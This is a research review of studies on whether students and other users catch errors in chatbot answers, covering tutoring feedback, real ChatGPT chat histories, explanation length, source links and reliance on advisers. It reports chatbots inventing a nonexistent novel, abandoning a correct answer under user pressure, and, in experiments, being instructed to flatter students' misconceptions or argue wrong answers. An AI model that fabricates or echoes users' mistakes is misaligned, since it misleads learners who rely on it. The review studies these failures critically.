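Some errors are obvious even to a student who knows very little. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines feedback that language models wrote on statistics exams. In one example, a student who had entered €0.30 where the model expected 30 cents would quickly see that their answer was correct. A fluent but wrong explanation of a statistical concept is harder to catch, because the student would already need to understand the concept. This is the researchers' judgement, and they did not test which errors students noticed.

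Li, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* that most learners struggled to detect a teaching chatbot's factual errors, even with reading materials and the internet. According to Stevens News, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, despite an incentive to do so. Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who did not. The study was only partly experimental, so differences between the learners may account for some of that gap.

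| Study | Check available without already knowing the subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Krupp and colleagues | None supplied | Students rated good over a third of the wrong answers they rated |
| Ding and colleagues | Exam key | Students agreed with 55% of wrong answers |
| Deutsch and Oca | None supplied | Students accepted 7.9% of wrong answers |
| Stamatakis and colleagues | None supplied | Scores rose in one course and barely changed in the other |
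| Carreira and colleagues | Verifier, most useful when the specification was given | Average score rose from 9.36 to 17.39 |
| Li and colleagues | Reading materials and the internet | Learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error |

The table's outcomes were measured differently, so they can't be used to rank the checks, but they do show that having a check available is not enough. Students with an exam key still agreed with wrong answers, and most people in the video experiment did not watch the clip that would have shown the assistant's error. The Dafny verifier was harder to ignore because running it was part of the exercise and it reported specific errors. Checking an answer against reading material takes more work, because the student must suspect a particular claim, find the relevant passage and understand it well enough to see the conflict.

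Asking the same question again is an easier check, but it can fail when the chatbot repeats its mistake. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 mechanics questions 100 times, starting a new conversation each time. On two questions, it chose the same wrong answer all 100 times. A student who took the repeated answer as confirmation would have become more confident in a mistake.

### How much does prior knowledge protect?

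Students who know a subject can check a chatbot's answer against what they know. A student who knows that a ball thrown upwards slows as it rises can reject a solution in which it speeds up, even if they cannot finish the calculation. Someone without that knowledge has to judge the answer by how it reads. Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, argues that fluent output can therefore be most persuasive to the learners least able to challenge it.

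This protection weakens when the student and the model make the same mistake. In the comparison by Stamatakis and colleagues, about half of GPT-4o's wrong answers were also the most common wrong answer among students. A student with that misconception would see the chatbot's error as confirmation.

The best evidence that prior knowledge helps learners detect chatbot errors comes from a randomised experiment with 252 learners. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave them twelve mathematics problems. Three groups received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of it, and a fourth group received no feedback. Learners who had scored higher on a test beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback. However, prior knowledge did not significantly change how feedback affected their learning.

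In the experiment by Krupp and colleagues, ChatGPT users who scored higher on a physics pretest also did better on the Olympiad problems (a rank correlation of 0.37), while students' ratings of their own physics knowledge did not predict their scores. Students who know more physics would probably do better with any tool, so the correlation doesn't show that they were better at catching ChatGPT's errors.

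In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) recorded the screens, eye movements and spoken thoughts of 21 beginners writing a short program to decide whether a list contained more positive or negative numbers. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Some students used the tools to write code they already had in mind and ignored unhelpful suggestions. Others lost track of the problem or followed suggestions that led them away from a solution.

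One student misread the task as counting even and odd numbers. After the student typed a few lines, Copilot supplied nearly all the code for that wrong task. Automated tests rejected the program but didn't show that it solved the wrong problem, and the student kept looking for small mistakes and asked ChatGPT about them. After rereading the assignment several times, the student noticed the misunderstanding and had a correct program within three minutes.

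The ten students with these difficulties accepted an average of 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.5% for the other eleven. These rates include both good and bad suggestions, so they don't measure overreliance. Students with lower course grades also tended to have more difficulties.

Prather and colleagues conclude that AI tools could be widening the gap between stronger and weaker beginners. They found a gap but can't tell whether AI widened it, because every participant worked with AI. Five of the eight kinds of difficulty they recorded had already appeared in an earlier study of 31 students, done before these tools existed. The other three, such as constant interruption by suggestions, involved the tools more directly. Researchers would need to randomly assign both weaker and stronger students to work with or without AI to find out whether it widens the gap.

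### A better score is not the same as learning

Twenty of the 21 beginners finished the program, so their results alone would have hidden most of these difficulties. Struggling students often thought they had done better than they had. One said that ChatGPT had helped validate their own approach, but the recording showed that they had got the solution from it.

The large improvement in the Dafny study has the same limitation. Carreira and colleagues measured what students could produce with ChatGPT but did not test whether the students could later write a similar program alone. The student who went from zero to 19 points may have learned something from the code, but the score is not evidence that they did.

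Relying on wrong answers during practice can leave students unprepared for a test. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes an experiment in which most pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot asked it for the answers. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time, and pupils copied its mistakes onto their practice sheets. They were then poorly prepared to solve similar problems on their own.

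Wrong feedback does not always prevent learning, though. In Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, learners whose feedback always contained errors improved more than those who received no feedback. They also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion. The researchers think these learners noticed the errors and worked harder to resolve them. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly, although that may be due to chance.

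It is still unclear whether generative AI improves learning in science and mathematics on average. Mahmoud describes a 2026 meta-analysis that statistically combined many studies and initially found a positive effect. Studies with positive results are more likely to be published, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the evidence favoured no overall effect. Individual results varied widely, as one would expect if some students use a chatbot to practise and others use it to avoid practising.

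## What do students do in their own chats when an answer looks wrong?

In several of the studies above, researchers asked students to judge each answer, which may have made the students more suspicious than usual. Records of real conversations, where nobody asks them to do this, show whether they object, ask again or move on. However, the main records date from 2022 to 2024 and involve old versions of ChatGPT.

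### Quiz sessions with ChatGPT

In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), Zheng, Hao and colleagues studied group study sessions at Johns Hopkins University in autumn 2023. The sessions supported introductory courses such as mathematics, physics and economics, and students normally worked with human peers. In three weeks of the term, ChatGPT (GPT-4) replaced the peers for the first 30 minutes of sessions while students answered quiz problems. Of the 216 students assigned to use it, 182 consulted it on at least one problem, producing 315 conversations.

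The researchers coded each conversation in four stages: whether ChatGPT's statements were correct, whether they addressed the student's question, whether the student followed them, and whether the student's final answer was right. Teaching assistants graded the final answers. GPT-4o assigned the other three labels, after its labels matched those of human coders in more than 85% of test cases. The scheme leaves out the student's first answer, because someone still learning a topic may not have one.

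Overall, students followed ChatGPT in 52% of conversations. The table regroups the published counts.

| ChatGPT's statements | Conversations | Student followed | Right after following | Right after not following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and on topic | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 of 131 (50%) | 35 of 81 (43%) |
| Correct but off topic | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 of 2 | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |

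Students followed wrong statements nearly as often as correct, relevant ones. They were also slightly more likely to finish with the right answer after following wrong statements (57%) than after following correct, relevant ones (50%). This is probably because "wrong" covers any factual error or contradiction in a conversation, even if ChatGPT also gave the right answer. In one example, ChatGPT gave both −617.00 and −618.67 for the same calculation, and the second was correct. A student who used the correct figure would still count as following a wrong answer, so the 54% is not an overreliance rate. If the labels are right, students followed ChatGPT to a wrong final answer in at most 13 of the 56 conversations that contained an error (23%).

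In 66 conversations, students followed correct, relevant advice and still got the problem wrong. One student received the right formula relating heat to entropy but divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvin. The researchers label this student as having followed ChatGPT but state the opposite when they explain the example, so the label was evidently hard to apply.

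Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not overrely on ChatGPT in general. They point out that students more often ignored correct, relevant advice and failed (46 conversations) than followed wrong advice and failed (13). But ChatGPT gave correct, relevant advice almost four times as often as it made errors, so students had many more chances to ignore good advice. The two failures occurred at about the same rate. Students ignored the advice and failed in 22% of the cases where it was correct and relevant, and followed it and failed in 23% of the cases where it was wrong.

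Almost half of the students (87 of 182) consulted ChatGPT on only one problem, although they saw three on average. Fifty-eight of those 87 got that problem wrong. The researchers suspect that a bad first experience put some students off, but others may have preferred their human peers or needed no help.

### What students typed after a wrong answer

For *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at a university in the northeastern United States. The histories contain 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. They coded a sample by hand and used GPT-4o to label the rest. They analysed the same messages again in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), so the two papers are not independent evidence.

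Students rarely objected explicitly. In the chats examined in the 2026 paper, they used "wrong" 80 times, "doesn't work" 34 times and "are you sure" six times. By comparison, a phrase they copied along with multiple-choice questions appeared 1,391 times.

Some objections included a correction. When ChatGPT calculated the mean of some scores as 11, a student asked, "isnt it 12.167?", and ChatGPT apologised and agreed. Another student noticed that it had overlooked a number belonging to two sets. A third could spot the mistake without knowing the subject, because ChatGPT had marked three of four statements as true and then said that the total was two.

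Other students could see that an answer had failed but not why. One was trying to work out what input a program in assembly, a low-level programming language, would accept. The student wrote messages such as "thats still wrong" and "doesnt work, its a differnt sequence". Ammari and colleagues report that ChatGPT apologised in 15 of the conversation's 91 turns but never produced a working fix, and the student gave up. The researchers chose their examples from students who used ChatGPT for a long time or increasingly often, so the examples can't show how often an objection leads to a better answer.

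The phrase "I apologize" appeared 415 times in the chat histories. ChatGPT also apologised when it declined a request, so not every apology followed an error. In a statistical model of weekly use, the number of apologies a student received was the strongest predictor of heavier use the following week. The researchers conclude that an apology matters more than a correct first answer.

The data can't support that comparison, because none of the 42 categories in the model counts correct answers. The model also treats an apology with a correction the same as one without. A student with a large assignment may receive more apologies one week and send more messages the next only because the assignment takes two weeks.

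A student's objection does not prove that ChatGPT made an error. In a 141-turn session, a student asked a multiple-choice question about a null hypothesis, the default assumption in a statistical test. ChatGPT correctly chose B. The student insisted on A and kept resubmitting the question, and ChatGPT changed its answer three times, ending on A. In their 2026 paper, Ammari and colleagues quote one of the student's messages, "i said its A, so say that", as an example of how students respond when ChatGPT fails, but the longer transcript in the 2025 paper shows that ChatGPT had been right. The student may have believed the answer was A or may have been testing whether ChatGPT would give in. Later in the session, the student submitted commands with deliberate mistakes to see whether ChatGPT would accept them.

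### Checking the details, or leaving

The 2026 paper sorts students' behaviour into five types. The rarest, which it calls "trust calibration", is visible doubt and checking, such as asking ChatGPT whether it is sure. The paper does not measure whether students' trust matched ChatGPT's accuracy. Only seven of the 36 students showed this behaviour. The other 29 may still have corrected ChatGPT, because the researchers counted most corrections of particular mistakes separately. Students seldom went from correcting an answer to questioning whether ChatGPT was reliable in general.

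Students often accepted the general idea of an answer but checked or rejected its details. One student wanted an object that rival groups in a story were searching for, and ChatGPT suggested one that they already had. The student kept the idea of an object but rejected the suggestion. In a ten-turn conversation about a chemical engineering problem, another student accepted the general method but told ChatGPT, "you forgot to include the density", and supplied a corrected equation. A student in a long geology session occasionally questioned an answer, once asking, "are you sure its not piedmont".

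This can be a sensible way to use a chatbot, since a good outline is useful even if some facts in it are wrong. But the student has to know the subject, and the approach fails when the outline itself is wrong.

Many students left the chat without objecting. One asked for recent young-adult novels, and ChatGPT recommended *Floodlight* by Anna Godbersen, a book that did not exist, with a detailed plot summary and a publication date of January 2022. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and ended the session. The researchers saw similar exits after ChatGPT gave references it could not support, though they don't report how many.

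Ammari and colleagues interpret these exits as unspoken distrust. That is possible, but a student who asks where to find a book may well believe that it exists. The chat history would be the same whether this student left because they had stopped trusting ChatGPT or because they were going to look for the book in a library.

### An argument over duplicated code

Even students who object to an answer may not conclude that the chatbot is wrong. In *Give me the code* (2024), Alves and Cipriano examined ChatGPT logs from 69 students at Lusófona University in Portugal, most of them in their first year of a computing degree. The students worked alone or in pairs on a program that read a large file about musical artists, and the course encouraged them to use ChatGPT. The logs date from the 2022/23 academic year, when most students probably had GPT-3.5.

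One group had written a function, a self-contained piece of code, that probably wasn't working as they expected. The exchange went as follows:

1. The students showed ChatGPT the function and asked what they could improve.
2. ChatGPT suggested removing duplicated code. The function contained none, so this could not have been the cause of the problem.
3. The students looked for the duplication, could not find it, and disputed the claim.
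4. ChatGPT repeated the claim over several turns. The students asked whether it was sure and "what about the first piece of code i showed you?"
5. The students kept asking for more information, and the argument ended without a solution.

The researchers later read the function, confirmed that it contained no duplicated code, and concluded that the students could not conceive that ChatGPT was wrong. But the students did doubt ChatGPT, since they argued with it and asked if it was sure. They lacked the confidence to treat their own failure to find duplicated code as evidence against its claim. An experienced programmer who found no repeated code in a short function would reject the claim, whereas a beginner may assume that they missed something.

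The students seem to have given ChatGPT no information about the fault. They first asked about possible improvements, and the one later message that Alves and Cipriano quote does not mention a failed test or a particular line. Asking ChatGPT to copy out the two duplicated passages would have helped the students more than asking whether it was sure, because they could have compared the passages with their own code.

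The course's automatic tests could not settle this argument because they checked whether a program gave the right results, and a program can pass or fail whether or not it has duplicated code. Another group knew that their program was failing a test but could not see the test's code. They asked ChatGPT for examples of files that might cause the failure and then described how their function worked, but ChatGPT never helped them find the problem.

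### Noticed errors and missed errors

Students say they encounter errors far more often than they openly doubt ChatGPT in the chat histories. *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (Ibitoye and Popoola, 2026) surveyed 225 students, most of them in computing, between February and April 2026. About 84% said they had received incorrect or confusing answers, and 35% said they sometimes copied or relied on output without fully understanding it.

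These percentages may come from a group of about 31 students, although Ibitoye and Popoola state that 166 answered the rating questions. No whole number out of 166 gives their figure of 83.87%, but 26 out of 31 does, and the other percentages they report for students' difficulties also match whole numbers out of 31. Written answers from a larger group still support the general finding. When 102 students described a difficulty they had had with a chatbot, the most common kind was incorrect, invented or contradictory information, with 46 mentions.

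The survey is consistent with the chat histories, because a student who has noticed one error in three years can truthfully say that they have received a wrong answer, even if they never challenged it in the chat. The survey also covered different students, at least two years later.

Students can't report errors they didn't notice, so the survey question can't measure the share they miss. Suppose two students each remember five wrong answers, but one received six and the other received 50. Both would answer the question the same way, although the first missed one error and the second missed 45.

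Measuring that share requires marking every answer, including those nobody questioned. The quiz study did this, though with imperfect labels. The chat-history studies relied on GPT-4o to label wrong answers, and in most of the examples they print, ChatGPT is already admitting a mistake. Their counts may therefore miss errors that neither the student nor ChatGPT pointed out.

Chat logs can also make students look less careful than they are. If a student runs the code, opens a textbook or asks a friend, the log doesn't show it unless they mention it in the chat. The survey gives only a rough idea of how common such checks are. Of the 111 strategies that students described for getting useful results, 46 involved giving the chatbot more context and 16 involved verification. Even 16 may be too high a count for checks on the chatbot's answers, because the paper's example is a student who used the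 chatbot to check their own answers.

In the quiz study, students gave their final answer about two minutes after ChatGPT's last message, on average. The record doesn't show whether a student spent that time checking the answer in a textbook or copying it out.

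## Why do wrong answers convince people?

Researchers can rarely tell from chat logs why a student accepted an answer. They can learn more from experiments that change only one feature of an answer, such as its length or tone.

### Confidence and length

When a language model picks option C on a multiple-choice question, researchers can see the probability it gave to C, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with readers' confidence in the answer. The researchers showed 301 US participants 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the answers themselves. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now outdated.

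The researchers measured calibration error and discrimination. For calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If readers are 90% sure of a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, that group's gap is 0.30. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

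| Model and questions | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Readers of the multiple-choice answers overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-4o, the readers' calibration error was only slightly larger than the model's own. But with all three models, readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' internal probabilities separated the two fairly well.

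The choice of questions probably exaggerated the overtrust. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model's internal probability for its answer was low. GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. A reader who expected 85% accuracy would have been right about the larger set but overconfident in the experiment. The choice of questions can't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that ability doesn't depend on their overall level of confidence.

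In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers were more confident in longer explanations but no better at spotting errors. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest.

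Readers were also less confident in answers that began "I am not sure". In the experiment, the phrases about certainty did not depend on the model's internal probability. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the probability, discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. They had chosen the cut-offs for a match using the same data, which can inflate the result, but the figure for GPT-3.5 was still 0.649 when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried.

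Better judgement of the chatbot's answers did not lead people to give better answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who doubts an answer may still follow it because they have no better answer of their own.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than its probabilities warrant. First, developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Second, a model writes its explanation after stating its answer, so the most likely continuation is text that supports that answer. The researchers did not test either idea.

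### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In the length experiment, every answer included a statement of how sure the model was. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of adding an explanation, links to sources, or both to a bare answer. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, along with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants did not know that half of the answers were wrong. The researchers produced the explanations by asking GPT-4o to justify the right answer to each question and, separately, the wrong one.

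| What participants saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People followed bare answers more often when the answers were wrong. This is probably because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

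Explanations led people to follow both right and wrong answers more often. The increase was larger for right answers, so overall accuracy rose slightly. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 27.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% without one. Their average confidence after seeing a wrong answer was also higher with an explanation, at 5.47 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.92.

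Interviews in the same paper suggest one reason. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine of them thought its explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. One said of a clear explanation, "I would put this on my homework and submit it". But GPT-4o could write a plausible case for either answer to the same question, so a careful explanation is weaker evidence that the answer is right than it would be if it showed how the model got there.

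In a study of 308 participants, including source links with a chatbot's answers made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. However, 189 participants never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of the time for those who had sources but opened none, though those who clicked may have been more careful already. The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a chatbot's sources. Sources also made people more confident in wrong answers, and some participants said that links made an answer seem more credible.

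Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People still followed wrong answers with contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance and involved only three questions, so the questions themselves may account for part of this difference.

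*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that people rely too much on a language model's explanation when they use it to check an AI answer. Participants checked answers that contained known errors, using a full document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They decided quickly with the explanation but were less accurate. With the retrieved passages, they worked faster than with the full document and did about as well.

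### Missing steps

A missing step is harder to spot than a contradiction because nothing on the page shows it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared the two kinds of flaw in a model's moral reasoning. Each of 800 US participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and the model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system on seven-point scales.

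The researchers also counted how often someone missed a flaw and gave a rating of at least five for agreement or trust. They report this in the main text and break it down in an appendix by whether the verdict matched the dataset's label.

| Flaw in the reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Missed it but agreed or trusted: main text | Same measure in the appendix: matching verdict, other verdict |
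|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | n/a | n/a |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 27.5% | 42%, 35% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% | 11%, 14% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% | 9%, 12% |

The two sets of figures are inconsistent. Each overall figure should lie between the two appendix figures for the same flaw, but none does, and the paper doesn't explain why. Missing steps rank worst in both sets, so the ranking is more reliable than any particular percentage.

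Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of these misses may be reasonable, since a reader may fill in an obvious step and correctly conclude that the argument works. But a reader may also fill the gap with a false assumption and be misled. Missing steps were also the most common flaw when the researchers had GPT-5.2 check reasoning from six current models.

The verdict influenced how people judged the reasoning. When the reasoning had no planted flaw, 4% of participants reported an error if the verdict matched the dataset's label, compared with 27% if it did not. Some people seem to have judged the reasoning to be bad because they disliked the conclusion. The same habit would make them less likely to examine an argument for a conclusion they already accept.

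Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error; 40.5% did so, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. These averages include cases where the reasoning was sound, so some of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Wording barely changed agreement or trust, but in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues it clearly affected how likely people thought an answer was to be right. The tasks may explain the difference, because people have their own views on moral questions but knew little about the test questions.

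### Agreement with the user's own mistake

In an ordinary chat, users often reveal what they think, and a sycophantic model may agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Invisible Saboteurs* with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each of two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted mistakes.

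Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a hidden list of the student's likely misconceptions. The researchers instructed only the highly sycophantic chatbot to support the student's beliefs. Without that instruction, the other chatbot corrected many of the misconceptions.

With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's score on new data. With the more sycophantic one, they achieved 4.8%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant.

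The students included misconceptions in their questions about equally often with both chatbots, and they relied on the two about equally overall. But they spent about 47% of their time overrelying on the more sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the other. One student got irrelevant code for a mistaken idea and spent several turns trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

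The experiment shows that students who rely equally on chatbots can do much worse with one that repeats their mistakes back to them. It doesn't show that people find agreement more persuasive than other wrong advice. The sycophantic chatbot gave students more bad advice to follow, and the researchers don't report what share of each chatbot's wrong answers students adopted.

Before and after each task, students rated how sure they were that 12 statements about the program were true or false. The less sycophantic chatbot moved their wrong beliefs significantly towards the truth, but the sycophantic one did not. However, one student dismissed an accurate warning from the less sycophantic chatbot and later rated that chatbot as less reliable because of the warning.

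Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve of them saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, although they thought the less sycophantic one had given them more alternative ideas and improved their program more. Some blamed their own questions when the sycophantic chatbot helped them poorly.

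The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between ordinary chatbots. The researchers made one chatbot more sycophantic, and the hidden list made the other unusually good at correcting mistakes. They also encouraged students to state their theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) ran a larger experiment with a newer model in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was, and it gave them more examples. Of those who used the chatbot with its default behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random sequences of even numbers.

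Examples can mislead even when they are all true. Suppose someone guesses that the numbers rise by two, and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. In probability theory, a new example *d* changes the odds between two rules as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(*d* | rises by two) / P(*d* | all even).

There are 125,000 ordered triples of even numbers from 2 to 100, and only 48 of them rise by two. If the chatbot had picked an even triple at random, 8, 10, 12 would favour "rises by two" by about 2,600 to 1. But if it chose the example to fit the guess, the example is no evidence of which rule is right. Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly logical person will become more confident in a wrong guess if they mistake examples chosen to fit it for independent evidence, so this can happen without laziness or wishful thinking.

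### Saved effort or misplaced belief?

There are two broad explanations for why people accept wrong answers. One is that checking doesn't seem worth the effort. The other is that people believe the answer is right, or at least overestimate the chatbot's accuracy.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue for the effort account. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, where checking an explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to check and when right answers paid more. These studies did not involve chatbots, but Shaw and Nave's participants also overrode more wrong answers when they received rewards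 and feedback.

This account helps explain why sources and explanations had different effects when answers were wrong in Kim and colleagues' experiment. An explanation made up of unfamiliar facts is no easier to check than the answer it supports, whereas a link leads to evidence. The account is also consistent with many people never clicking a link, and with some people in the video experiment not watching a short clip.

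The belief account better explains why people are so sure of wrong answers. Someone who skips a check only to save effort should know that the answer might be wrong. Yet people in the film experiment were far more confident with AI, even though its answers were nearly always wrong. The students with the sycophantic chatbot were not avoiding work either, since they spent much of their time trying to make bad advice succeed.

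The two accounts can also work together. In a simple version of the effort account, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *r* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is how accurate the user thinks the chatbot is, *r* is the chance that a check would find and fix an error, *V* is the value of a right answer, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose a right answer is worth $1, checks fix half of all errors, and checking costs 10 cents' worth of effort. A user who thinks the chatbot is 95% accurate expects to gain 2.5 cents from a check and skips it. If the chatbot is really 70% accurate, a check is worth 15 cents. The user is weighing effort sensibly but starting from a false belief.

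According to *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people overestimated how much time and effort AI saved them on simple tasks. After using AI, they overestimated the time savings even more and then used it more often.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone why someone copied an answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that copying without checking may reflect low motivation or not knowing that language models make things up. The tendency to trust longer answers fits both explanations, since judging an answer by its length saves effort and also leads to false confidence. Failing to notice missing steps fits both too, because finding them takes work and people may not look if they already accept the conclusion.

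Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by asking people how accurate they think a chatbot is, then showing them its errors. People who had overestimated its accuracy should start checking its answers more. People who already expected that many errors, but had decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, should check about as much as before.

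## Do people learn to discount an unreliable chatbot?

People who overestimate a chatbot's accuracy could correct that belief by seeing it make mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether they do. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a helium balloon in a car moves forwards or backwards when the car speeds up (it moves forwards). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

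In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, with hidden instructions on which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. How often participants gave in during the fifth shows what they had learned from the first four.

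### An adviser with a record

The 123 undergraduates in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in Experiment 2 did not.

| Adviser's record | Won the final disagreement, with feedback | Won the final disagreement, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When people received feedback, they gave in to the always-wrong adviser significantly less often than to the always-right one. They gave in to the half-right adviser at a rate between the two, which did not differ significantly from either. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference to how often people gave in.

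The 61% is less bad than it looks, because participants had been least sure about the final question, with an average confidence of 21%. The researchers estimated that people this unsure would change their answer about 40% of the time by chance. On the earlier questions, where average confidence was 91%, participants sided with the always-wrong adviser in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. They had learned to keep answers they were sure of, but many still followed the adviser when they were unsure, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

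People learned about the adviser from feedback, but the feedback did not help them judge the final answer. When they disagreed with the adviser on the final question, they accepted its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, by contrast, people who received both feedback and rewards became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

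People without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, they gave in to the always-right adviser in 83% of disagreements and to the always-wrong one in 53%, so they rejected many false claims about questions they felt sure of. Yet by the fifth conversation they gave in to both advisers equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The students who could not find the duplicated code that ChatGPT insisted was there were in a similar position.

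### Where the abstract's figures come from

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants may have differed. Experiment 3 fixed this by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made participants much harder to persuade on the last question, where the adviser always argued against the answer they had given correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct.

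| Share who switched to the wrong answer | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

All eight figures are overreliance rates, because the adviser was wrong in every one of these final conversations. The paper's abstract presents the four conversation figures as how often people trusted helpful and unhelpful models, so a reader could easily mistake the 67% for good news. It means that two-thirds of the people whose adviser had a perfect record until then, confirmed by feedback, followed its advice and gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

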